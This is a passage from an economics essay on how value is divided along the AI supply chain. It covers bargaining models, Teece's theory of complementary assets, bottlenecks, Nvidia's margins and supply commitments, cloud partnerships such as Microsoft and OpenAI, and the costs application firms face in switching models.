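So a provider may gain more from a mediocre product it has already launched than from a better one it only threatens to launch. But the rule depends on the details of the bargaining model. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions from a related model, and that the outcome can be indeterminate if a bargainer can leave right after the other side refuses its offer.

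"Equal bargaining power" also has a more exact meaning in these models. If time is what pushes the parties to agree and offers follow quickly on one another, the provider's share is

r_A / (r_A + r_P),

where r_A and r_P are the rates at which the application firm and the provider discount future income. A start-up that is short of cash and discounts at 30 percent a year, facing a provider that discounts at 10 percent, gets a quarter of the value. If both sides instead worry mainly that the talks will collapse for some outside reason, the split moves back towards equality.

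Many application firms sign up online and pay the posted price instead of bargaining. In a model where one side makes all the offers, that side has all the power. A provider that posts one price for everyone still can't take all the value, because firms earn different amounts from the same computing. If one firm makes $100 from each review and another makes $20 from the same amount of computing, a provider that can't tell them apart must either charge at most $20, which leaves the first firm at least $80, or charge more and lose the second.

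### How better AI moves the split

Progress in AI changes the alternatives on both sides. The example can show four of these changes, one at a time.

| Improvement | Change in the example | Effect on the ceiling | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rival models | A review with model 2 rises from $40 to $90 | Provider 1 falls from $60 to $10 | Application firm |
| Cheaper application building | An identical application appears, with only one model available | Application firm falls from $100 to $0 | Provider |
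| Easier entry by providers | The provider's own application rises from $0 to $60, with only one model available | Application firm falls from $100 to $40 | Provider |
| Lower switching costs | Moving to model 2, worth $90, costs $5 instead of $30 | Provider 1 falls from $40 to $15 | Application firm |

An application firm's earnings may not rise steadily as rival models improve. If the firm has to leave provider 1 before it can earn anything with model 2, a $40 alternative doesn't help it, because it already gets $50 by bargaining. Once the alternative is worth more than $50, each further dollar goes to the application firm. A firm that multihomes, or uses several competing models at once, can do better. It could keep serving the law firm with model 2 during a dispute and earn the $40 in the meantime, so under Nash's formula it would get $70. This gives application firms a reason to pay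 for a connection to a second model even when it is clearly worse than the first.

If applications become cheaper to build, the law firm might build the tool itself, a possibility the table leaves out. Switching costs also matter at more than one point in the chain. If AI agents make it easy to move a law firm's files and routines from one application to another, the application firm loses in the same way that its provider loses when code becomes easy to move.

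When several of these changes happen together, the law firm is unlikely to keep paying the full $100, so it should be treated as a player too. Provider 1 adds $10, because the independent application could use model 2 to produce a review worth $90 after switching costs. The independent application adds $40, because provider 1 could now serve the law firm directly with its own $60 application. Provider 2 adds nothing. However they bargain, the AI companies can keep at most $50 in total, and the law firm gets the rest. If someone then launches an identical independent application, the law firm gets at least $90.

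This complicates Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument that the surplus should go to the layers above and below the model companies. In the example, easy switching reduces the provider's share, but the application firm keeps what the provider loses only if it is itself hard to replace. Otherwise the customer gets it, and the total value of AI can grow while the firms in the middle earn very little from it.

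These claims are hard to test because a firm's added value depends on how much value would have been created without it. *Estimating Value Creation from Revealed Preferences* describes a wide gap between the theory and the empirical work, in which researchers have had to use proxies for added value. For AI models, the difference in benchmark scores is an obvious proxy but not a very good one. Two extra points may be worth nothing to a firm that summarises email, and a great deal to a firm whose tool needs them to pass a bank's threshold.

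### Teece on who profits from an invention

The example takes each firm's alternatives as given. Teece asked where those alternatives come from, and in particular why inventors so often end up with little of the value. He published his answer in 1986 and revised it in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*.

His main case is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also sold records and made films. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973 and did well at first. But the machine was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI couldn't provide these and was slow to realise how much they mattered. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take the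 scanner apart to learn how it worked. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries.

Teece explains the outcome partly by the *appropriability regime*, the conditions that make an innovation easy or hard to copy. The regime is tight when patents work or the inventor can keep the knowledge secret, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose when anyone can use the idea, as with the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources. EMI's regime was loose enough to let rivals in, although courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims and the company continued to receive royalties.

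The rest of the explanation concerns *complementary assets*, which are whatever else a firm needs to make, sell and support the product. Teece classifies them by whether the product depends on the asset and whether the asset depends on the product.

- *Generic* assets need no tailoring to the innovation. A factory with ordinary equipment can make running shoes, apart from the moulds for the soles.
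- *Specialised* assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping needs trucks more than trucks need containers, because a truck can go back to carrying other loads at low cost.
- *Co-specialised* assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops needed the engine.

An inventor with tight protection against copying can license the invention or take its time acquiring the other assets it needs. If copying is easy but those assets are generic, the inventor can buy them on ordinary terms. The inventor is in a weak position when copying is easy and someone else owns a specialised or co-specialised asset. If that owner has a complete monopoly over the asset, the invention has many suppliers while the asset has only one, and Teece thinks the owner could conceivably take all the profit.

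The EMI case is persuasive, but it isn't enough to support the whole theory. In 1977 the US government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which cut the market severely just as EMI's rivals arrived. This would hurt a company that depended mainly on scanners more than it would hurt General Electric. Teece also started with firms already known to have won or lost, which makes it easy to find the decisive asset. Identifying that asset before the competition began would be a harder test of the theory.

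How value is divided also depends on timing. Early on, firms compete over basic designs and produce in small volumes, so specialised assets are of little use. Once one design becomes dominant, firms compete on price, and access to factories and distribution decides who wins. By then, the inventor may have chosen the wrong design. De Havilland's Comet jet entered service more than six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had committed too much to the design to switch.

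A language model is hard to place in this scheme because the regime is tight for the particular model and much looser for what the model can do. Teece writes that trade secrets work only if a firm can sell its product while keeping the underlying technology hidden. A provider that sells access through an API does this, since customers see the model's answers but not its parameters. But hiding the parameters doesn't stop another company from training a comparable model, and the OECD's count of eight developers offering the best quality at some price suggests that several have. Under Teece's theory, this makes the other assets a firm needs to sell legal AI important, such as links to a law firm's files or the standing to answer for mistakes.

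### Why a widely useful technology can be hard to profit from

*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) uses AI as an example of an *enabling technology*, one that keeps improving and makes further inventions possible in the industries that use it. Teece argues that the inventor of such a technology usually captures a tiny fraction of the benefit because so many industries can use it.

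Pilkington, a British glass maker, is his best example. Its float process, introduced in 1959, had cut the cost of making plate glass by more than a third by 1962 and by about 75 percent by 1974. Pilkington had strong patents, but as a family-owned company it couldn't build plants all over the world. It licensed the process for 6 percent of revenue instead, so most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers.

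Teece gives several reasons why the inventor of a technology used in many industries struggles to capture its value. The inventor cannot own the complementary assets in every industry, and nobody knows at first what the technology will be worth. The inventor also sells an input to other firms instead of a finished product, which makes it harder to charge each user according to what they gain. Its bargaining position is weak because it can't credibly threaten to exploit the technology alone.

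The last of these is the provider with no application of its own, which gets $50 instead of $60 or $80. In 2018, AI developers could reasonably have been expected to remain in that position. They now sell directly to customers in many industries, as Anthropic did to Freshfields, so the threat is more credible than Pilkington's was. Unlike float glass, a general model reduces the new equipment and expertise its maker needs for each industry. But the model provider still lacks much of what a bank or hospital needs, and Teece's argument applies to whatever it lacks.

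A small share of the benefit can also be a large profit. Teece is mainly concerned that inventors will invest too little if they receive only a fraction of what society gains, but an investor in Pilkington might have been happy with 6 percent of the revenue from much of the world's flat glass.

### Bottlenecks

A system often performs only as well as its weakest part. Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016) define a technical bottleneck in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks* as a component that holds back the whole system because it is scarce or not good enough. Bottlenecks therefore affect how much value the firms create together and which firms have power over the others.

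Baldwin (2014) argues in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* that a bottleneck begins as a technical problem. Whoever solves it can profit from the solution if property rights or the boundaries between firms keep others from offering the same thing.

How much value a company adds by solving a problem depends on whether others can solve it too. Suppose a legal AI application often cites the wrong cases, and a review is worth only $30 because lawyers have to check everything. A reliable citation service would raise the value to $100. If only one company can supply it, that company adds $70. If five companies can supply equally good services, each adds nothing because the others could replace it, even though the problem is just as serious. Saying that X is the bottleneck in AI can therefore mean that X is holding back progress or that the owner of X will make a lot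 of money, and the first doesn't imply the second.

Bottlenecks also move. Teece observes that faster mobile networks may raise the profits of companies that sell video while the network operators pay for the new equipment. A firm that relieves one bottleneck may make some other part scarce, so chips and cloud capacity may not remain the obvious places to profit from AI that they now appear to be.

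### Who does what, and who takes what

Teece's original article uses an awkward example, the IBM personal computer of 1981, which he presented as a triumph of complementary assets. The technology was ordinary, but IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published enough technical information for outsiders to develop some 3,000 compatible hardware and software products by mid-1983. Teece noticed that other firms were selling clones but still thought IBM's return must have been attractive.

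That may be true of the early years, but Jacobides and MacDuffie (2013) recount that value soon moved from the companies that assembled computers to Microsoft, which owned the operating system, and Intel, which owned the microprocessor. IBM had bought both parts from them and opened the rest of the design, which made assembly easy to copy while the operating system and the processor stayed scarce. This put IBM in the same position as one of the identical applications in the example, competing with the others for the same model.

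Michael Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier developed a theory of such cases in 2006. They call the division of labour in a sector, with its rules and roles, the *industry architecture*, and it governs how firms divide the value they create. Teece had mostly advised inventors to own or control the specialised assets they need. Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier argued that a firm can often profit without owning them if it keeps its own part hard to replace and encourages competition among the firms that supply the other parts. Their theory separates two things that Teece's concept of co-specialised assets combines: complementarity and *mobility*, which is how easily one supplier can replace another. A firm benefits when its product and those of the adjacent layer are highly complementary, and the suppliers in that layer are easy to replace. For example, Microsoft needed computers to run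 Windows but didn't depend on any particular company to make them.

Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, used data on the US computer industry to study whether a segment can draw value from the rest of the sector when it has a *kingpin*, a firm that stands well above the others in its segment. They measured each segment's share of the sector's total market capitalisation and examined how conditions inside the segment affected changes in that share. They call their evidence exploratory, and it should be treated as exploratory for AI too. Share prices reflect what investors expect firms to earn, and investors may be wrong about who will eventually profit. Causation could also run the other way, if a segment's rising value gives one firm the chance to pull ahead. The market value of a company such as Microsoft also covers several layers of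 AI and much business outside AI.

In personal computers, value moved from computer makers to component suppliers such as Intel. This became a standard prediction for other industries, and cars are the best-known case where it failed. Around 2000, carmakers were handing more work to outside suppliers, and General Motors and Ford spun off their parts divisions. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015), in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, explain that carmakers still kept most of the value because they controlled the customer's experience, guaranteed the quality of the whole car and managed the supply chain. No supplier of a single part gained a position like Intel's. Outsourcing doesn't by itself move profits to suppliers, so an application firm that rents its AI model may keep most of the value, as carmakers did, or lose it to the model's supplier, as computer makers lost it to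 Intel.

Customers can try the same strategy. *Who profits from industry 4.0?* argues that owners of factories that use robots, sensors and AI can keep value from moving to outside automation and data firms by developing methods that use their own knowledge of how production data arise. The evidence comes from the automotive industry, but a law firm that knows why its contracts are written as they are has a similar advantage over its software suppliers.

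### Making the next layer competitive

A firm can make a neighbouring layer competitive in several ways. It can publish its interfaces so that more companies can build on them, as IBM did, or it can give a technology away. AT&T licensed the transistor widely and almost free, apparently because it bought a lot of telephone equipment and would gain from competition among the manufacturers. Teece thinks AT&T missed the transistor's value outside telecommunications, though as a regulated company it had limited room to exploit it. Google pays for much of Android and earns its money from search advertising.

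In AI, every layer has a motive to encourage competition in the others. A model provider gains when many application firms compete for the same customers, so it has a reason to make applications easy to build. An application firm gains when it can choose among many models, so it has a reason to support open-weight models, even if it seldom uses them. A cloud company gains when many developers need its computers. These strategies partly offset one another, and the customer benefits when they all succeed, as the law firm example showed.

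A provider that takes too large a share damages the source of its own profit. Suppose an application costs $15 to build. If developers expect the provider to take all $100 of value afterwards, no one will build it and the provider will get nothing. The provider has to leave developers at least $15 and, because they spend the money before they see the terms, convince them that it won't take more later. A promise to share revenue is worth more in a long contract, since an orchestrator may become less generous once its ecosystem dominates.

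When a sector has two scarce layers, separate owners can charge so much that both they and their customers are worse off than under a single owner, a problem Antoine-Augustin Cournot described in the nineteenth century. Suppose 100 law firms value a service differently, so that 100 − p of them would buy it at p dollars. Producing it takes a chip and a model, each with a single supplier and no running cost. One company that owned both would charge $50, sell to 50 law firms and earn $2,500. Two separate owners would each charge about $33, since neither considers that raising its own price reduces the other's sales. The total price would be about $67, a third of the law firms would buy, and the owners would earn about $2,222 between them.

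Teece doubts that this matters much in practice, because markets rarely stay settled long enough. He adds that Intel and Microsoft did not harm consumers, since competition among computer makers kept prices low. But that competition could remove only the computer makers' own margin, not the margins on the processor and the operating system. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that model companies buy from a monopolist in each layer, the suppliers' separate margins would make AI more expensive and reduce its use, leaving less value for all the layers to divide.

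## What chip makers and cloud companies earn from model developers

Of the companies that supply model developers, Nvidia comes closest to the monopolist that Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent. Nvidia spent about 8 percent of revenue on research and other operating expenses, which left about 67 percent as operating profit. Revenue had doubled in a year, and the gross margin had risen slightly.

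### From the customer to the chip

Suppose an application firm buys $100 of access to Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. The marketplace keeps $16 and Anthropic gets $84. Anthropic spends $60 of that on computing rented from a cloud company, perhaps the same one. That company needs $30 of the $60 to pay for Nvidia equipment, if it spreads the purchase price over the equipment's working life. The other $30 covers buildings, electricity, staff and its own profit. At current margins, Nvidia makes about $20 of operating profit on its $30. Anthropic has $24 left for researchers, all other costs and any profit.

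The $60 and $30 are invented, but the $16 comes from a reported figure. Anthropic reportedly made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales, or 7.5 percent of Anthropic's total. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, puts Anthropic's revenue that year at nearly $4.6 billion and its operating loss at more than $8 billion. On these figures, the marketplaces would have taken roughly $350 million, which is small compared with operating costs of over $12 billion. The estimate is rough, partly because AI companies seem to differ in whether they count such sales before or after the cloud company's cut.

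The example also makes the flow of money look steadier than it is, because cloud companies buy the chips before the customers pay. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports data centre sales of $75 billion for the quarter to April 2026. That spring, OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling at a rate of about $18 billion a quarter, according to company announcements collected by Peterson. Many of the chips serve other companies and uses, but a good part of Nvidia's current income depends on what its customers hope to earn later.

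Spending plans have grown quickly. For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. These plans total up to $740 billion for four companies, whereas earlier in the year the OECD had cited a forecast of $660 billion for five.

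Figures for market share are much older. According to the OECD brief, in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing, and the three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of the cloud market. The OECD took both figures from work by Gambacorta and Shreeti. They predate most of the data centres now in use. The GPU figure leaves out the AI chips Google designs for itself, which are not GPUs, and the cloud figure covers ordinary storage and computing as well as AI.

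### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Nvidia sells more of the data centre with each generation of chips. In August 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave investors rough figures per gigawatt of data centre capacity, recorded in FactSet's transcript *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia earned about $18 billion with its Hopper chips and $25 billion with Grace Blackwell, and he expected about $40 billion with the new Vera Rubin. The cost of the whole data centre rose from about $30 billion to $60 billion. On these figures, Nvidia's share of the cost rose from about 60 percent to two-thirds, partly because it added networking equipment and general-purpose processors that customers could have bought elsewhere.

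CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, ties developers to Nvidia in a different way. Engineers have spent years writing and tuning AI programs with it. To move to another company's chips, they have to rework the parts closest to the hardware and test the result. In the terms used earlier, that effort has low fungibility. The chips are highly fungible because almost any AI developer can use them. A cloud company that loses a tenant can rent the same Nvidia machines to the next one, which reassures its lenders. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, emphasized this on the August call.

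CUDA makes it harder for Nvidia's smaller customers to switch chips than for its largest ones. Suppose a company would have to spend $100 million to rework its programs for another chip. For a company about to buy $10 billion of hardware, that adds 1 percent to the bill and may well be worth paying. A hospital group with $50 million to spend would not consider it. The largest customers should therefore be the first to leave, which gives Nvidia good reason to look for smaller ones. Sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies rose from 41 to 45 percent of its data centre revenue in the year to July 2026. The shift may be smaller than it looks, since the large companies also rent capacity from some of these smaller customers.

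Nvidia also organises its suppliers. Suppliers hesitate to build production lines for parts that only AI systems need unless someone promises to buy them. Nvidia has made purchase agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which are adding capacity to make substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Michelin never gave garages a comparable reason to invest in its PAX tyre.

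### Chips designed by the customers

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia. By August 2026 OpenAI was also promoting its own chip, Jalapeño. Avoiding Nvidia's margin is an obvious motive. The equipment that costs the cloud company $30 in the example costs Nvidia about $7.50 to make. If the cloud company could have its own version made for the same amount, and that version were only half as good, it could buy twice as much and still pay only $15 plus the cost of the design work.

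Electricity complicates this calculation. If a buyer needs twice as many of the weaker chips to do the same work, it also needs about twice the power and space, and a site with a fixed power supply would produce half as much. A shortage of power therefore favours the company whose chips do the most work per megawatt. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as its previous system, but that compares only Nvidia's own products, so it doesn't show how far ahead of Google or Amazon Nvidia is.

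The evidence is mixed on whether Nvidia is essential. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that Anthropic would run on its infrastructure for the first time, starting with one gigawatt. Anthropic may have rented some Nvidia chips through cloud companies before then, but it was already a leading developer, so a direct relationship with Nvidia can't have been essential. Yet in August 2026, despite years of work on its own chips, Amazon agreed to install another two million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. The agreement shows that Amazon's Trainium chips have not replaced Nvidia's. It is weaker evidence that Amazon prefers Nvidia's chips, because in a shortage a cloud company will buy nearly any good chip it can get.

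Huang answered the threat by saying that most such chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's equipment does every stage of the work and is available in every cloud. Even if he is right, a customer can gain from having its own chip without replacing Nvidia altogether, because a working alternative strengthens its position in a dispute, as a second-best model does for an application firm. The gain is probably small for now, since Nvidia could immediately sell the rejected chips to someone else. It should affect prices only when supply catches up with demand.

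### The memory shortage of 2026

Nvidia's suppliers gained power over it during 2026. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, which comes mainly from three companies, and memory prices rose faster than Nvidia had expected. In August Kress warned that the gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to settle at 72 to 73 percent once Nvidia's own price increases took effect. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the January quarter. At that revenue, a fall of about three points from October's margin would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion, much of which would presumably go to the memory makers.

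Three competing suppliers can raise prices like this when demand exceeds their combined capacity. Competition between equally good suppliers should leave each with little added value only while they have spare capacity. Suppose an AI chip is worth $100 with its memory, the memory costs $10 to make, other costs are zero, and each of three suppliers can make memory for 40 chips. If customers want 80 chips, any two suppliers can meet the demand, so the third adds nothing. If customers want 150, all three together can serve only 120. Losing one would mean 40 fewer chips, so each supplier now adds 40 × $90 = $3,600. The bottleneck has moved to memory because demand grew faster than production capacity, even though the number of suppliers and their product stayed the same.

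Nvidia responded by committing to purchases far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They reached $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July, and Nvidia attributed the July increase mainly to memory. By November they stood at $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts memory purchases in the July quarter at "up to" $160 billion. That equals the entire increase for the quarter, so memory's share was probably somewhat less.

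These promises secure supply and may leave less memory for rival chip makers. They also put Nvidia at risk because, as of July, it was due to pay $267 billion of the $279 billion by January 2029, whether or not demand for AI chips held up. Supply still fell short. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales could double in the following financial year, but the company expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70 percent. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, then raised the forecast to 75 percent.

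In *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (2010), Adner and Kapoor separate components from complements and predict the effects of such shortages. They tested their predictions on the makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, between 1962 and 2005. When the hard problems lay upstream, in the components, the technology leader's advantage grew because its rivals had to work through the same problems later. Hard problems downstream, in the complements, reduced the leader's advantage because customers could not yet make full use of the better machine, which gave rivals time to catch up.

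Ray uses this to argue that scarce components favour the largest cloud companies, which can spend enough to secure supply on terms that smaller rivals can't match. More spending won't help them where customers have not reorganised their work around AI, as he thinks is true of Copilot. Both points are plausible, though the statistical evidence comes from an industry with far fewer firms and much slower change. The prediction also concerns a leader's position against its rivals, and a leader can pull ahead of them while losing ground to its suppliers. In 2026 Nvidia's sales doubled, but the memory makers took a larger share of the revenue from each system.

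### Sites, power and credit

A finished data centre is a complement to Nvidia's chips, because a customer can't use the chips without a building and electricity. By Adner and Kapoor's reasoning, a delay in getting these gives Nvidia's rivals time to catch up. Banks won't finance all the data centres that the leading model developers want, because the developers are young companies without long credit histories. So Nvidia has started to back them with its own credit.

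The largest case is a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the obligations there. In return, with limited exceptions, the site will house only Nvidia equipment. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The arrangement weakens OpenAI's outside option, because OpenAI can keep developing Jalapeño but can't make much use of it in Ohio.

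Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, called neoclouds. It promises to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and receives a share of the rental income above that level. Kress said that Nvidia therefore gets paid twice, first for the hardware and then from the rent. She didn't mention that Nvidia also gains from more competition among cloud companies, much as Microsoft gained from having many makers of personal computers. Neoclouds compete with Google, Amazon and Microsoft but don't design chips. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

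Fortune (2026) reported in August that investors were uneasy about how circular these deals are. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers, which spend much of their money on computing. It has also agreed to rent $29 billion of cloud services, some of it presumably from companies that buy its chips. Nvidia answers that it could move the equipment to other customers if one failed. This answer is reasonable if a single developer fails, but much less so if demand for AI falls everywhere at once. Kress expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI developers that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet. The gross margin does not reflect the risk that Nvidia will have to honour its guarantees, so it probably overstates how much value Nvidia will keep.

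### Cloud companies in four roles

A cloud company can be a model developer's supplier, investor, sales channel and rival at the same time. Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company, sells access to Claude through Vertex and offers Gemini to the same customers. When a customer chooses Claude over Gemini on Vertex, Google loses a sale of its own model, but it still collects a marketplace fee, may earn rent on the computing Claude uses, and gains if its stake in Anthropic becomes more valuable.

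A cloud company that profits from a developer's success has less reason to obstruct it. The OECD worries more about the opposite case, in which a company active in several layers favours its own model, bundles it with other services or gives it better prices. A cloud company that already sells a model can also keep earning from it during a dispute, which strengthens the company's bargaining position.

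The marketplace fee is limited because developers also sell directly. If Amazon asked for 40 percent, Anthropic could offer customers a discount for leaving Bedrock. Some customers would stay anyway, since a bank that already has a contract and security approval with Amazon may not want to repeat the process with Anthropic. A reported fee of around 16 percent suggests that this convenience is worth something, but not that cloud companies control access to the customer.

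Chip makers and cloud companies have a firmer hold on model developers through long computing contracts. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. For roughly 80 percent of that, Anthropic either must pay whether or not it uses the capacity or has no right to cancel. If the payments were spread evenly, this fixed part would be about $41 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized sales in May 2026 were just over $47 billion, though they were growing very fast.

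Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts with it. They could switch to another model within weeks, while Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers. But its contracts with suppliers also protect it from price increases like the one memory buyers faced in 2026, as long as they fix the price as well as the quantity. So the obligations don't by themselves show that the suppliers got the better deal, since Anthropic may have wanted a firm commitment as much as they did.

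### How Microsoft's terms with OpenAI changed

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best-documented example of how such a bargain changes. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion, and that OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged this exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which obliged OpenAI to offer Microsoft new business first. By June OpenAI had signed with Google and with CoreWeave, a neocloud. In October Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal too.

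OpenAI and Microsoft changed their payments to each other in April 2026. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped, as Peterson reports from OpenAI's announcement. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. Barnett, writing before this amendment, describes OpenAI's payment as a reported 20 percent of profits. Because OpenAI spends more than it earns, 20 percent of profits might be nothing, whereas 20 percent of revenue would be about $4.8 billion a year at its March 2026 sales of about $2 billion a month.

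The cap also changes what OpenAI gains from growth. At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI keeps $80 of each extra $100 in sales, before its other costs. Once its payments reach the cap, it keeps all $100. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap well before 2030 in any case, the payment works more like a fixed debt than a tax on sales, which gives OpenAI more reason to cut prices and expand.

These changes fit the theory quite well. In 2019 few companies would have supplied computing on this scale to an unproven laboratory, so Microsoft's added value was high. By 2025 several companies wanted the business, and Microsoft could no longer insist on being the only supplier. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted more computing than Microsoft cared to build, in which case exclusivity had become a burden and Microsoft lost little by giving it up. Under the April terms, OpenAI got a cap on what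 it owes Microsoft, and Microsoft no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI. It is hard to say which company did better without knowing the size of the cap.

### Dependence or a division of labour

The OECD sees a risk that preferential partnerships with the leading chip and cloud companies will give a few developers an advantage that others cannot overcome. Barnett thinks this fear is premature. He argues that the partnerships are a sensible division of labour, in which large companies supply money and computing and developers supply research. Most are not exclusive. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple, rents from several clouds and has undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Its investors have also put money into other developers. Microsoft, for example, has backed two of OpenAI's competitors, Mistral and Inflection.

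Barnett adds that critics should compare the partnerships with what would have happened without them. Venture capital funds might not have risked enough on OpenAI in its early years, and Google and Microsoft would probably have developed the models in-house instead. This argument is persuasive for 2019 but less so for 2026, when investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a single round, although some of those investors also sell it computing.

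His investment data are less informative than they seem. He counts the AI firms that each of 13 large technology companies backed between July 2019 and December 2025, for a total of 648. But this method gives Microsoft's stake in OpenAI the same weight as its stake in FarEye, a logistics software company. The totals are also inconsistent, with Microsoft investing in about 96 AI companies in the text but 25 in the table.

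Barnett's argument about exclusivity is stronger, and the terms that Microsoft gave up are good evidence for it. They are also evidence against Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim that each supplier is a monopolist, at least for cloud computing. But a developer can depend on a supplier without an exclusive contract. Anthropic can rent from anyone, but it would pay twice if it left capacity unused and rented the same amount elsewhere. The Ohio lease, which came after Barnett wrote, is close to exclusive for the chips.

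OpenAI is also an unusually favourable case, because every cloud company wants its business. A small developer whose contract lets it use any cloud may still find only one willing to supply it on credit.

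## How easily application firms can change their AI model

Model developers owe their computing suppliers fixed payments for years, but many of their large customers could reportedly leave within weeks. A customer can use that freedom only if its product works about as well with another model, and finding out takes some work.

### What a firm has to redo

The table extends the loan-contract example to each part of a product.

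| Part of the product | What carries over | What the firm has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions to the model | Their purpose and most of the wording | Adjustments to the new model's habits |
| Evaluations | Test questions and correct answers | The test runs and the study of new errors |
| Tuning | Training examples, if the firm may reuse them | The training |
| Tool connections | The tools and the data behind them | The way the model calls them |
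| Compliance records | Documents about the firm's own security | Approvals that name the old model |
| Customers' expectations | The brand and the screens | Explanations of changes in speed, tone or refusals |

In a regulated business, approvals can be the slowest part of changing models, because the firm has to wait for its customers. Nzembayie and Urbano, in *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, point out that young firms often tie themselves to a provider. A start-up that adopts a provider's safety and testing tools wins the trust of large customers sooner, but its logs and compliance documents then follow that provider's rules and vocabulary, which makes them harder to use with another provider.

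Some firms protect themselves with an *abstraction layer*, their own software that translates each request into the format a provider expects. This makes the code portable, but it can't make a new model behave like the old one, so the firm still has to test the product and renew its approvals.

### Switching and multihoming

A firm that moves its work to another model incurs switching costs at the time of the move. If it instead multihomes, meaning it uses several models at once, it incurs those costs in advance and has to keep testing every model, but it can then shift work between them within minutes.

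A routing service removes much of the technical effort of changing models. The leading one, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through a single API. It can send each request to the cheapest or fastest company that runs the chosen model, or to a second model if the first fails. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee when a customer buys credit.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on multihoming, using firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were mainly experimenting.

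But these figures count models rather than providers, and OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period. A firm that used a large and a small OpenAI model counts as a multihomer even though it depended on one company. A firm that used an OpenAI model through Azure and Claude through Amazon could look as if it used only one model. Shares of usage may also understate how much a second model helps a firm negotiate, since sending it even 5 percent of requests is enough to keep a tested alternative ready.

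### More models and lower prices

Application firms have many more models to choose from than they used to. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD recorded an increase from 9 to 47 developers and from 22 to 453 active language models. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. A developer that offers the best quality at a particular price usually keeps that position for only a few months.

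Demirer and colleagues report a much steeper fall in price, about a thousandfold in two years. They track the cheapest model that matches GPT-4, while the OECD index covers language models as a whole. A firm whose task needed no more than GPT-4's ability could have got the larger saving only by changing models.

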